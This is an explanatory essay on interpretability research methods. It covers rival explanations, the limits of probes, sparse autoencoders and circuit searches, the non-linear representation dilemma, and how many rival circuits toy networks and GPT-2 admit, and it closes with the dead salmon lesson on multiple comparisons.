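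Physicists have run into the same problem with shared assumptions. Rovelli (2016), in *The dangers of non-empirical confirmation*, notes that supporters of string theory call it "the only game in town", and that supporters of loop quantum gravity, a competing theory, say the same of theirs. Each group is right given its own assumptions, but Rovelli argues that any theory has no alternatives under suitable assumptions, and that those assumptions may be false. Similarly, a researcher who insists that an explanation must be a small set of neurons has excluded many rivals before the search begins.

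Oriti (2017), in *No alternative to proliferation*, goes further and rejects the argument. The first explanation of a new phenomenon has no alternatives, and it would be absurd to believe it more for that reason. Oriti thinks that once scientists have had time to search, there are always other proposals, and people who claim there are none have really just judged them unpromising. The argument then only reinforces the consensus those judgments produced.

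Oriti's first point is correct but doesn't refute Dawid and colleagues, since F requires a considerable effort to find alternatives. Anyone who wants credit for finding no rivals therefore has to fund a search for them. Oriti's second point fits quantum gravity better than interpretability, where there is often only one account because nobody has tried to produce another, and s is then close to zero. Dawid (2020), in *Meta-Empirical Confirmation*, argues that taking this kind of evidence seriously is a reason to pursue alternative research programmes rather than suppress them, so he and Oriti are closer on the practical question than they seem.

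### Does interpretability have a track record?

Researchers usually cannot measure s directly. Dawid (2017), in *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics*, concedes that scientists may have found no alternative because they "have not been diligent or clever enough", and that the No Alternatives Argument alone cannot rule this out. His remedy is the meta-inductive argument, which uses the record of earlier theories in the same field. Suppose theories without known alternatives usually succeeded once scientists could test them. If those theories had many undiscovered alternatives, it would be surprising that scientists so often held the right one, so their success suggests that alternatives were scarce.

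Dawid and colleagues propose using such a record to set the prior for Y. In the worked example, a good record might raise the probability that there are no rivals from 0.3 to 0.7. P(T) would then be 0.69 before anybody searched, and a weak search that found nothing would raise it only to 0.70, so almost all the confidence would come from the record. Dawid answers Menon the same way in *Does the No Alternatives Argument need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* (2021), arguing that the priors needed for substantial support are plausible in a successful research field.

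Oriti insists that the record include failures as well as successes, so that it gives a success rate. He also requires evidence that scientists backed the theories mainly because they lacked alternatives. Physicists can cite the Higgs boson, discovered in 2012, as a success, but Rovelli points to the supersymmetric particles that many theorists expected at the same collider and that did not appear. Kyle Stanford's history of overlooked rivals supports the opposite inference from past cases, that there usually are alternatives nobody has thought of.

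Nobody seems to have measured how often interpretability explanations that survive a serious search for rivals also hold up in later tests. Many explanations could not be counted. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) judges that many current mechanistic interpretations fall short of the standard of a properly falsifiable hypothesis. According to *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), researchers who find a circuit in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, typically don't know whether it exists in the next larger model or in a copy trained from a different random start. It is also hard to say which past cases are similar enough to count. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) asks what it would mean for circuits in two models to be the same.

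The cases we have are mixed. Early work on image models found neurons that responded to one class of object, and these looked like a promising way to understand the models. But as Hu and colleagues recount, a neuron's selectivity turned out to be a poor guide to its importance for the task, although interventions showed that some interpretable neurons did have a function. Cammarata's car-and-dog circuit is another failure, and a worrying one because it had persuaded so many people. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes a wider pattern of findings that hold up locally but not more broadly. For instance, removing a circuit suppresses a behaviour on the test inputs, but the circuit proves brittle on other kinds of input.

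*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) provides more direct evidence. This preregistered study examined how GPT-2 Small predicts who receives something in a sentence. (After "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", the correct next word is "Mary".) Mahale searched for circuits under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published implementations, and 7,561 of them yielded a circuit. Mahale summarised each circuit in a brief statement of which layers dominated and how large the circuit was. Pairs of these statements differed 73% of the time. The most common statement was that the behaviour came mainly from early layers, and the next most common was that it came mainly from late layers.

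Some of this disagreement is only a difference in circuit size. When Mahale compared circuits of equal size and looked only at the layers, the figure fell to 27%, against 38% for random circuits, so the method does detect something. The study also covers only one model and one task. Still, a team that had used a single combination of settings would have found one circuit and no rival, while a colleague with equally defensible settings could easily have found a rival. That is fairly strong evidence that s has been low, at least for claims about where a behaviour is located.

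Claims about which algorithm a circuit carries out may hold up better than claims about which parts carry it out. Hu and colleagues cite work in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant across training and model size while the parts changed. As with the Higgs mechanism, the general claim held up better than the specific one. A few such cases are not enough to establish a success rate, but they suggest that the field should keep separate records of how often each kind of claim holds up.

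Interpretability researchers could build those records much faster than physicists can. String theorists rely on indirect arguments because they cannot run the decisive experiment, but the Lion King researcher can write down what the film reading predicts for twenty new questions and get the answers the same day. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) also judges interpretations by whether they predict a model's responses to new inputs, and finds that some causal experiments give a misleading picture of which interpretations will do this. If teams recorded their predictions in advance and published the failures, the field would eventually learn how often an explanation with no known rival is right.

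## How do interpretability methods limit what can be proposed?

Every interpretability method rules out some rivals in advance, because it can output only a limited set of explanations, called its hypothesis class. If the real mechanism lies outside that set, the researcher will get either nothing or the closest explanation in the set, and more data won't help.

### Probes and the Othello board

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property from a model's activations. For a yes-or-no property, a linear probe computes w·h + b from the activation vector h and predicts yes if the result is positive. It can only produce explanations of the form "this layer carries this property along direction w". The researcher has to choose the property and supply labelled examples, so a probe never finds a property that nobody thought to label. It also doesn't show whether the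 model uses the property.

A linear probe tests only whether a property can be read along a single direction. Suppose two neurons each output 0 or 1, and the property to detect is that exactly one is on (XOR again). No straight line separates the two "yes" cases from the two "no" cases, so the best linear probe gets three of the four right.

This limit once misled people about a real network. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules. It learned to predict legal moves, and they tested whether it also kept track of the board. Linear probes trained to classify each square as black, white or empty got about a fifth of them wrong, while probes with a hidden layer, which can read non-linear codes, got less than 2% wrong. Li and colleagues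 concluded that the model represented the board non-linearly. When they used the non-linear probes to edit the activations, the model's predicted moves changed to match the edited board.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) then labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" instead, from the viewpoint of the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes read the board almost perfectly. A black disc is "mine" on black's turns and "yours" on white's, so "black" is the XOR of "mine" and "white's turn". The non-linearity had come from the researchers' choice of variables. The first account fitted its data and had passed an intervention test, but it had no rival stated in different terms.

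### What the SAE objective rewards

An SAE needs no labels, which removes one restriction and adds others. For an activation vector x, it computes a strength fᵢ ≥ 0 for every feature on its list and rebuilds x as

$$\hat{x}=b+\sum_i f_i\,d_i$$

where each dᵢ is a direction of length 1 and b is a constant. In the standard design, training adjusts all of these to minimise

$$L=\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i$$

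The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises the total strength of the features used. λ sets the balance between them. Another common design, TopK, drops the second term and keeps only the k strongest features.

The equations build in two assumptions, linearity and sparsity. The explanation is linear because features combine by addition, and a feature that is twice as strong contributes a vector twice as long. The penalty makes it sparse. An SAE would return a list of sparse, linear features for almost any activations, so such a list is no evidence that the model's own concepts are sparse and linear. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that SAEs yield plausible features even for networks with random weights.

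*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) found language models that place the days of the week around a circle. Suppose the circle has a radius of 1, with Monday at angle zero and Tuesday a seventh of the way round. An SAE could rebuild Tuesday from the circle's two axes, with strengths 0.62 and 0.78, at a penalty of 1.40λ, or from a separate Tuesday direction with strength 1, at a penalty of λ. If the list has room, training therefore favours seven separate day features, and no entry on the list stands for the circle. Engels and colleagues did find circles with the help of SAEs, by looking for clusters of related features, but they had to suspect that there was something to find beyond the individual features.

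The design of an SAE also limits which concepts it can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) showed that each type of SAE fixes the shape of the region in which a feature can be active. In the standard type, a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so no single feature can match a concept that occupies a small region surrounded by other concepts. A TopK SAE separates concepts by their angle instead, but it uses the same number of features on every input, so it handles a mixture of simple and complicated concepts badly. In the paper's experiments, SAEs failed to recover concepts that broke the assumptions of their design. Hindupur and colleagues built a new type that handles both problems, but it has assumptions of its own.

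Even when an SAE's design is fixed, the features it finds depend on the random seed that sets its starting weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in this seed. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, only about 30% of the features were shared between seeds. If an explanation used five features picked at random from one SAE, the chance of finding all five in another would be about 0.3⁵, or 1 in 400. Researchers don't pick features at random, though, and the ones they pick may well be more stable. TopK SAEs depended on the seed more than standard SAEs did. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to break up the activations, not as the definitive list of what the model uses.

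When a researcher has only one SAE explanation, it may lack rivals only because every candidate had to be built from the features of a single SAE, trained with one random seed.

### Circuits and ready-made algorithms

A circuit search outputs a subset of a model's parts and connections. Researchers must first decide what counts as a part, such as a neuron, an SAE feature or a larger block. Most searches also depend on the assumption that altering a part by itself will show how important it is.

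A search that removes one part at a time can miss parts that back each other up. Suppose a model answers correctly as long as either part A or part B works. Removing only one of them changes nothing, because the other still works. The search therefore gives both a score of zero and leaves them out, although removing the two together would destroy the behaviour. Testing every pair would catch this, but 300 parts form 44,850 pairs. A mechanism with two backups would require testing triples, of which there are about 4.5 million.

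The what-then-where approach starts from a proposed algorithm. Its hypotheses are limited to algorithms that somebody has written down and to the places where the search can look. Distributed Alignment Search, for example, rotates a layer's activations into new coordinates and tries to make a few of them behave like a variable of the algorithm. It has to assume that the network stores the variable linearly.

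Some networks don't store each item along its own directions. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, studied networks that read a sequence one item at a time, keep a running summary of it, and are trained to repeat it. The smallest networks stored the items from all positions along the same directions but at different scales, like the digits of 352. To find the 5 from the size of that number, one must first subtract the hundreds. The paper calls these "onion" representations. A researcher who searched for the second item with a rotation would fail to find it, and might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't store it.

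Larger networks trained on the same task did learn linear representations, so onions may be peculiar to networks that are short of space. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites more recent evidence of unusual shapes in language models, including a circle for the days of the week and a helix for numbers. Whether these are exceptions depends on what "linear" means. For Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn, features only have to add and scale, so a single feature can have several dimensions. A circle can count as linear under that definition, but an onion can't.

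### Descriptions in words

A newer family of methods uses one language model to describe another model's activations in ordinary language. These methods can propose anything the describing model might write, but they have to assume that a short description exists and that the describing model has been shown the right evidence. They can't propose a quantity that matches no human concept, even if the network uses it in a simple way.

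How much such a method finds also depends heavily on who or what writes the descriptions. In 2023 GPT-4 wrote short explanations of the neurons in GPT-2. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that these captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. Cammarata, who started that project, now blames much of the poor result on the tools of the time, though many people took figures like this as evidence about the neurons themselves.

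The newer results are much better, although they concern a different model and a different test. Tigges and colleagues silenced neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and replaced their strong activations with ones that a model had guessed from the written descriptions. This repaired 73% of the damage that could be repaired in this way. A model could also use the descriptions alone to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results are good evidence that the descriptions capture something real about when the neurons fire. They also mean that past failures to describe a neuron were weak evidence that it had no describable role.

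### Why not allow every kind of explanation?

More flexible maps might find onion representations that rotations miss, but the search still needs some limit on the map. Sutter and colleagues prove that without one, even a perfect match is no evidence for the explanation.

An alignment map φ is a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into new coordinates. To test whether a coordinate holds a variable, the researcher converts the activations from two runs, swaps that coordinate, converts back with φ⁻¹ and lets the network finish. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require φ to be a rotation. Sutter and colleagues make five assumptions:

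1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, some setting of the activations will produce any given output.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

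Under these assumptions, any algorithm for the task matches the network on every swap between inputs. The first XOR algorithm from earlier illustrates the construction. It outputs 1 when P ("at least one input is 1") is true and Q ("both inputs are 1") is false.

Under the second assumption, the activations determine which input the network received, and therefore what value Q should have. A complicated enough φ can write that value into one coordinate and encode the input in the others, even if the network never computes Q.

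If we swap the Q coordinate from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (1, 0), the coordinates read "Q is true, and the input was (1, 0)". No real input produces this combination, so we can still choose which activations φ⁻¹ maps it to. The algorithm outputs 0 in this case, and by the third assumption, some activations make the network output 0 too. We choose those activations, so the network and the algorithm agree on this swap.

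The same trick works for every other swap. The full proof goes layer by layer and uses the spare neurons to carry forward the information that later variables will need. The proof never depends on how the network actually solves XOR. The rival XOR algorithm would match just as well, because the map produces the match by acting as a kind of enormous lookup table.

A proof that such a map exists doesn't show that training would find it, so Sutter and colleagues tested this. In one task, a small network saw four items and had to judge whether the first pair matched if and only if the second pair did. When the map was restricted to rotations, IIA for two plausible algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, which seems to indicate where the network does the computation. With a flexible non-linear map, IIA was close to perfect at every layer. On an untrained copy of the network, the most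 flexible map reached more than 80%.

They then tested language models on predicting who receives something in a sentence. Their algorithm had a single variable, the order in which the two names appeared. They used four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, of which only the two largest ever learn the task. The flexible map reached an IIA of 100% on untrained versions of all four. On the two smallest models, it did worse after the models were trained than before.

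An untrained model has no mechanism for working out who receives a drink. A map this flexible is almost certain to score perfectly even if the proposed explanation is false, so by Bayes' rule a perfect score should hardly change anybody's mind. A researcher who widens the class of explanations enough to include the true one may also let in all the false ones.

In practice, a flexible map doesn't always fit an algorithm, even though the theorem implies that a match exists. Sutter and colleagues report that a third algorithm for the matching task, which copied the first item, stayed at about 50% with every type of map. They suspect that the flexible map was still too small.

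The better defence of causal abstraction is to require that the maps generalise. When Sutter and colleagues trained the maps on sentences with some names and tested them on sentences with other names, the maps failed, with a low IIA. This suggests that they had memorised facts about particular names. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025), which defends causal abstraction, also ties what a network computes to generalisation and prediction. The requirement is sensible, but the test cases have to differ from the training cases in the right way, since the same maps had done well on new sentences with familiar names.

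Another option is to go back to rotations. For the largest Pythia model, the IIA with a rotation rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, whereas the most flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout. Intuitively this favours the rotation, and Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but can't justify it formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may partly learn the task themselves. Researchers had the same unresolved argument about how powerful a probe should be.

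Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. A narrow class of maps may leave out the real mechanism, and a wide one may fit a mechanism that isn't there. They advise deciding case by case, and using linear maps where there is independent reason to expect linear features. So restricting the class needs evidence beyond the fact that the method requires it.

### Neurons or features?

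Researchers have recently debated one such restriction publicly, the choice of unit. Cammarata's claim in October 2026 that most neurons are already readable drew enthusiastic praise and some sharp criticism. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the claim uses the word "readable" too loosely. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture of interpretability. In the same article, Chris Potts of Stanford calls the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings are understood.

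The choice of unit affects which explanations researchers think of, as with the neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. Someone who expects superposition sees two unrelated features sharing a neuron and trains an SAE to separate them, so the natural candidates are "cat face" and "car front". Cammarata, who takes the neuron as the unit, asks what the two have in common and answers that both contain a V shape. These explanations are rivals, but a researcher who starts with one approach can easily miss the explanation suggested by the other. If the SAE succeeds in separating cats from cars, the researcher no longer sees one unit respond to both, which is what would have suggested the V shape.

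Cammarata describes another neuron that began by detecting "iy", grew to detect "diy" and finally responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might call its inputs unrelated. Cammarata calls this growth recursive generalization and thinks it explains most of the remaining cases that look like arbitrary mixtures. But an imaginative person can link almost any two things, so a proposed link has to predict something. A record of how the neuron changed during training is better evidence than a clever story about the finished neuron.

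Looking at a neuron's effects instead of its inputs also changes which explanations researchers can propose. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is consistent with the older finding that many neurons fire on unrelated inputs, because a neuron can contribute different concepts at different times.

An explanation made of readable parts can still be unreadable, which helps reconcile Nanda's reported view with Cammarata's evidence. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations they studied, and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction errors, rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9%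 in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has many more neurons.

Nobody can read an explanation with 286,000 parts, even if every part has a clear label. The model needs that many for its predictions in general, but a single behaviour may need far fewer, as the earlier circuits for capital cities suggest. inneratom-ai also found that the result for the model that Tigges and colleagues tested depends on which neurons are counted. That model sends each token through a few specialised blocks, called experts, and through one block that is always on, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. With that block's neurons included, their rule kept about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%, although a different way of ranking the neurons lowered this to 12%.

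Neurons have a clear advantage as a unit because they are already part of the network, and a random seed can't change the list of neurons in a finished model. Shone and Dunlap (2026) note in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that SAEs need a learned dictionary and probes need labelled examples. In their tests, neurons chosen without extra training generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

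Still, an account in terms of a few strongly active neurons will leave out any concept that the model stores as a pattern across hundreds of neurons, each only slightly active. In the small network that Sutter and colleagues trained to match pairs, groups of neurons generally fitted the proposed algorithms worse than rotated coordinates did. That network had only 16 neurons per layer, so the result is weak evidence about Qwen or Gemma, but neurons were the wrong unit for the question in that case.

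## How many rival explanations are there when all can be listed?

Once researchers have chosen a hypothesis class and a test, the network determines how many explanations pass, even if nobody has looked for them. Nobody can count these explanations in a language model, but a computer can list nearly all of them in a network with a handful of neurons. Such a list gives some idea of how many rivals a lone explanation may have.

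### When does a test single out one explanation?

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues borrow the notion of identifiability from statistics. They describe an interpretability task by three choices:

- a distribution μ over causal queries, which are questions such as "What would the network output if this neuron were 0?"
- a hypothesis class
- an error measure D, which compares the network's real answer to a query with the answer that an explanation predicts

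The expected error of an explanation e is

$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\left[D\big(q(\text{network}),\,S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

where q(network) is the real answer to query q and Sₑ(q) is the predicted one. The task is identifiable if exactly one explanation in the class minimises this error, leaving aside any differences that the researcher has agreed in advance to ignore. For IIA, the queries are swaps, all equally likely, and D is 0 when the network and the algorithm agree and 1 when they don't. The expected error is then 1 minus the IIA.

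The choice of queries can determine whether a task is identifiable. Suppose two neurons, A and B, each copy a single input X, and the network outputs 1 if either neuron is on. The candidate circuits are A alone, B alone, and both together. If the only query is what the network outputs on ordinary inputs, all three circuits always give the correct answer, because either neuron can pass X to the output without the other.

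Adding the query "What happens if someone sets A to 1?" rules out "B alone". The network outputs 1 whatever X is. Under "B alone", A is irrelevant and the output should equal X, which is wrong when X is 0. The same query about B rules out "A alone", so only the circuit with both neurons is left. As long as the class contains a perfect explanation, adding queries can remove perfect explanations but never add them. An explanation that has passed one kind of test may therefore have many more rivals than one that has passed several.

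### Two readings of one XOR network

In their earlier paper, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues trained tiny networks on logical functions and had a computer enumerate the explanations. One network computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. Call the neurons in its first hidden layer N1, N2 and N3. One of its circuits uses only N1 and N2 from that layer, and both neurons respond to the number of inputs that are 1:

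| Inputs | N1's activation | N2's activation |
|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | above 0.321 | above 0.693 |
| One is 1 | between −0.003 and 0.321 | between 0.230 and 0.693 |
| Both 1 | below −0.003 | below 0.230 |

An explanation made of logic gates has to treat each neuron as either on or off, so it needs a cut-off, and each neuron has two possible ones. If we cut N1 at −0.003 and N2 at 0.693, N1 is on when the inputs are not both 1, and N2 is on when neither input is 1. If we instead cut N1 at 0.321 and N2 at 0.230, N1 is on when neither input is 1, and N2 is on when the inputs are not both 1. On either reading, the later neurons make the network output 1 when the "not both" neuron is on and the "neither" neuron is off, which is correct for all four inputs. Both readings are consistent in the sense introduced earlier, but they differ on which neuron does which job.

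Méloux and colleagues list 24 consistent readings of this circuit, 12 for each way of assigning the two jobs. Some hardly differ, such as the first two, which differ only in how the output neuron would respond to a combination of signals that no input produces. Which job N1 and N2 each do matters more, because it changes the predictions. Suppose we copy N1's activation from a run on (0, 0) into a run on (1, 0). If N1 means "not both", it was already on, and the output should stay at 1. If N1 means "neither", it switches on, and the output should fall to 0.

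IIA includes this swap, but the consistency test doesn't. Méloux and colleagues also tested 56 formulas for XOR on the same network and found 12 ways to place a formula in its neurons that reached an IIA of 1. All 12 put "both inputs are 1" (or its negation) in N2, as in the second reading. None matched the first reading, so a more demanding set of queries eliminated a rival here.

Four formulas passed, so more than one explanation still remained, although two of the four are the same logic written differently. In the simplest formula, "at least one input is 1" could be in N1 or N3. Perhaps both neurons hold that value, just as A and B both held X. But a researcher who had found only the N1 version, with its perfect IIA, would have had no hint that N3 was involved.

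### How the counts change with the network

Another XOR network of the same size had 85 circuits that computed the function perfectly, with an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 readings. When Méloux and colleagues tried to place just two candidate algorithms in this network, they found 159 perfect minimal mappings, with some for each algorithm. (A mapping specifies which neurons hold each value in the algorithm, and "minimal" excludes mappings that another one extends.) Most of these explanations conflict with one another, so consistency alone gives very little reason to believe any one of the 45,500 readings.

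As Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. The medians exclude networks in which the search found nothing. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit reading.

The circuit counts are also lower bounds. To keep the search manageable, Méloux and colleagues considered only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network's parts, and they ignored readings in which several neurons jointly hold one value. But some of the explanations they counted separately differ very little, as the 24 readings show, so the exact totals matter less than how rarely there was only one explanation.

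XOR may be an unusually permissive test. It has only four possible inputs, so an explanation has few chances to be wrong, and a network that computes nothing else has more neurons than it needs. Some of the evidence supports this. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks of width three on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations per function fell as they added functions, up to four. Beyond four, they found no significant change.

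Other changes to the training helped less. Adding noise to the inputs reduced the average number of circuits from 52 to 29, but the total number of readings rose from about 107,000 to 285,000 because each circuit had more readings.

A language model performs far more tasks than these networks, which should reduce the number of rivals, and has far more parts, which should increase it. We can't tell from the toy experiments which effect is stronger. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers had only three neurons each, so this is mostly evidence about tiny networks. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in large models should show why. That is fair, but it would be better to look for rivals in large models.

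### Looking for a second circuit in a language model

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found one circuit for a task in GPT-2, then searched again with a penalty for every connection the first circuit had used. Each circuit had to work on its own, with all the model's other connections set to zero.

Chen and colleagues' main task was the one Mahale used, in which the model has to predict that Mary, not John, receives the drink. One circuit had 1,158 connections and the other 1,289, and both ranked the right name above the wrong one every time. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the 2,351 that appeared in either. On eight other benchmarks, the overlap was between 5% and 11%, and every circuit scored above 91%. Chen and colleagues also prove that circuits with little overlap must exist in a simplified model, which leaves out the normalisation steps and assumes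 that connections contribute additively to the answer.

However, a small overlap doesn't show that two circuits work differently, because a few shared connections can account for most of their behavior. Chen and colleagues ran their search for the drink task 20 times, and the resulting circuits had only 11 connections in common out of 7,382. Yet those 11 connections alone were enough to choose the right name more than 90% of the time.

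The original pair has a similar problem. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit from the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give. This happened even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. Either the 96 shared connections are crucial or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit. In both cases, the second circuit can't simply take over when the first is removed.

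Chen and colleagues reply that even the shared core isn't necessary. When they prohibited three of its connections, their search could no longer find a good circuit for the whole task. But the task mixes two kinds of sentence, which differ in the order of the names, and the search still found good circuits for each kind separately without those connections. This weakens the case for a single core, although a model that has to handle both orders may still rely on one.

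The overlap between circuits also depends on how success is defined. Chen and colleagues tested two definitions with another search method. The least similar pair overlapped by 6% when circuits only had to get the names right, compared with 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next word. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to connections that support the model's output in general rather than this task. They may be right, but the result also means that researchers who use the looser definition should expect to find more rivals.

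The number of rivals may also depend on the individual question. In three families of language models, Yavuz found that alternative neuron groups were common when a model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. The model was confident of "Scar", which is weak evidence that the Lion King account has fewer rivals.

### Does the smallest circuit win?

Preferring the circuits with the fewest parts shortens the list of circuits that work, but Méloux and colleagues found that it didn't single out one explanation in their experiments. They also ask whether we should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it has one extra node.

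The preference for small circuits has a worse problem in the network with neurons A and B. "A alone" and "B alone" are equally small, and exchanging the two neurons leaves the network unchanged, so no preference that treats them alike can choose between them. The preference for small circuits has also already ruled out the circuit with both neurons, the only one that predicts what happens when somebody intervenes. If a network does something in two ways at once, this preference will hide one of them.

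GPT-2 may be such a case. The smallest circuit that Chen and colleagues found for the drink task has only three connections, running from the input through one MLP and one attention head (a component that moves information between words) to the output. It chose the right name 86.7% of the time, compared with 100% for the full model. Removing any one of the three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. The three connections clearly matter, but the circuit does not explain how the full model can do without any one of them. Sparsity is a reasonable tie-breaker between circuits that do equally well on a demanding set of queries, but it cannot make up for a set that is too easy.

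### Many circuits, one mechanism?

All these circuits may be different partial views of the same mechanism, which is the strongest reason to be less worried about them. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models read a list of words in which a run of five words appeared twice, and had to predict the word that followed the run the first time. The rule was always the same, but the words came from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture. Three searches for each model in each of these five conditions gave 75 circuits.

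The circuits looked different. In the largest model, two circuits for different bands shared 36.6% of their connections on average, compared with 38.5% for two circuits for the same band. If the model handled rare and common words differently, connections found in only one band's circuit should help mainly with that band. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added these connections to the core shared by all the conditions, they helped with the other bands 81% to 97% as much as with their own. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

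The transfer test would mean little if it always gave this result, so Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small networks to follow two rules. After one cue, the network had to copy a word from the prompt, and after another, it had to give a memorised answer. In six of these networks, ablation confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits overlapped by 79% when they were for the same rule but by only 21% when they were for different rules, and the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. So the test can detect two mechanisms, at least in small networks designed to have them.

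Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped the models' internal states between bands and found an IIA of at least 0.94 in the four larger models. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the swaps worked best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24, where the state may already contain the answer. Two different mechanisms could produce the answer in the same form, and swapping would then work equally well for both.

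The evidence for a single mechanism is good for this copying task. A smaller replication on subject–verb agreement gave similar transfer results (94% to 99%). Harder tasks may be different. Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't test whether the same components carry different features for rare and common words. They also can't say how much of the variety in circuits comes from an unstable search and how much from parallel routes in the models. If most of it comes from the search, there may be fewer real rivals than circuits found.

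A coarser description can settle some disputes about location. In both readings of N1 and N2, the pair computes "neither" and "not both", and the readings differ only in which neuron computes which. But a coarser description of location wouldn't reconcile two different algorithms, such as the two for XOR introduced at the start. There is also no settled way to decide when two explanations are close enough to count as one. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that causal abstraction gives only a yes or a no, which makes it hard to compare partial or imperfect explanations.

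Agreement at a coarse level can also be too easy to get. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compared circuits made of large components with circuits made of individual neurons. The component circuits were consistent across examples of a task, but they consisted largely of the same MLP blocks whatever the task. The neuron circuits were specific to their task but varied across examples. The explanation "the MLPs do it" has few rivals because it gives almost no information about how the model does one task rather than another.

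Bayat Makou and colleagues found a related problem with scoring. When testing a circuit, many studies keep every outgoing connection of its components, including connections that the search rejected. This practice raised the accuracy of the core shared by all five conditions by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. Some coarse explanations therefore look faithful only because parts of the model outside the explanation contribute to the score.

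When several explanations survive, Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting all of them instead of picking one. In the XOR network, all 12 perfect mappings put "both inputs are 1" in N2, so that claim doesn't depend on which mapping is right. The claim that N1 holds "at least one input is 1" is less safe, because some of the mappings put that value in N3. A researcher who had found only one of the 12 could not have known which claim was safer.

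## Would the method have found the same thing in a random network?

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it what the people were feeling. They divided the scan into 8,064 small cubes, called voxels. In 16 of them, the signal was significantly higher during the photographs than during rest, and several of these formed a cluster in the salmon's brain cavity.

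The cause was uncorrected multiple comparisons. The analysis tested each voxel separately at a threshold of p < 0.001, which noise alone passes about once in a thousand tests. With 8,064 voxels, about eight should pass by chance. Neighbouring voxels also share much of their noise, so false positives tend to cluster. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxel passed, even at a much looser threshold.

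The simplest correction, named after Bonferroni, divides the threshold by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false positives below 5%, each voxel would need a p-value below 0.05/8,064, or about 0.000006. Less strict corrections limit the expected share of false positives among the findings. In the journal version of the study, Bennett and colleagues found that 67 of the 260 brain-scan papers one leading journal published in 2008 reported results without any correction.

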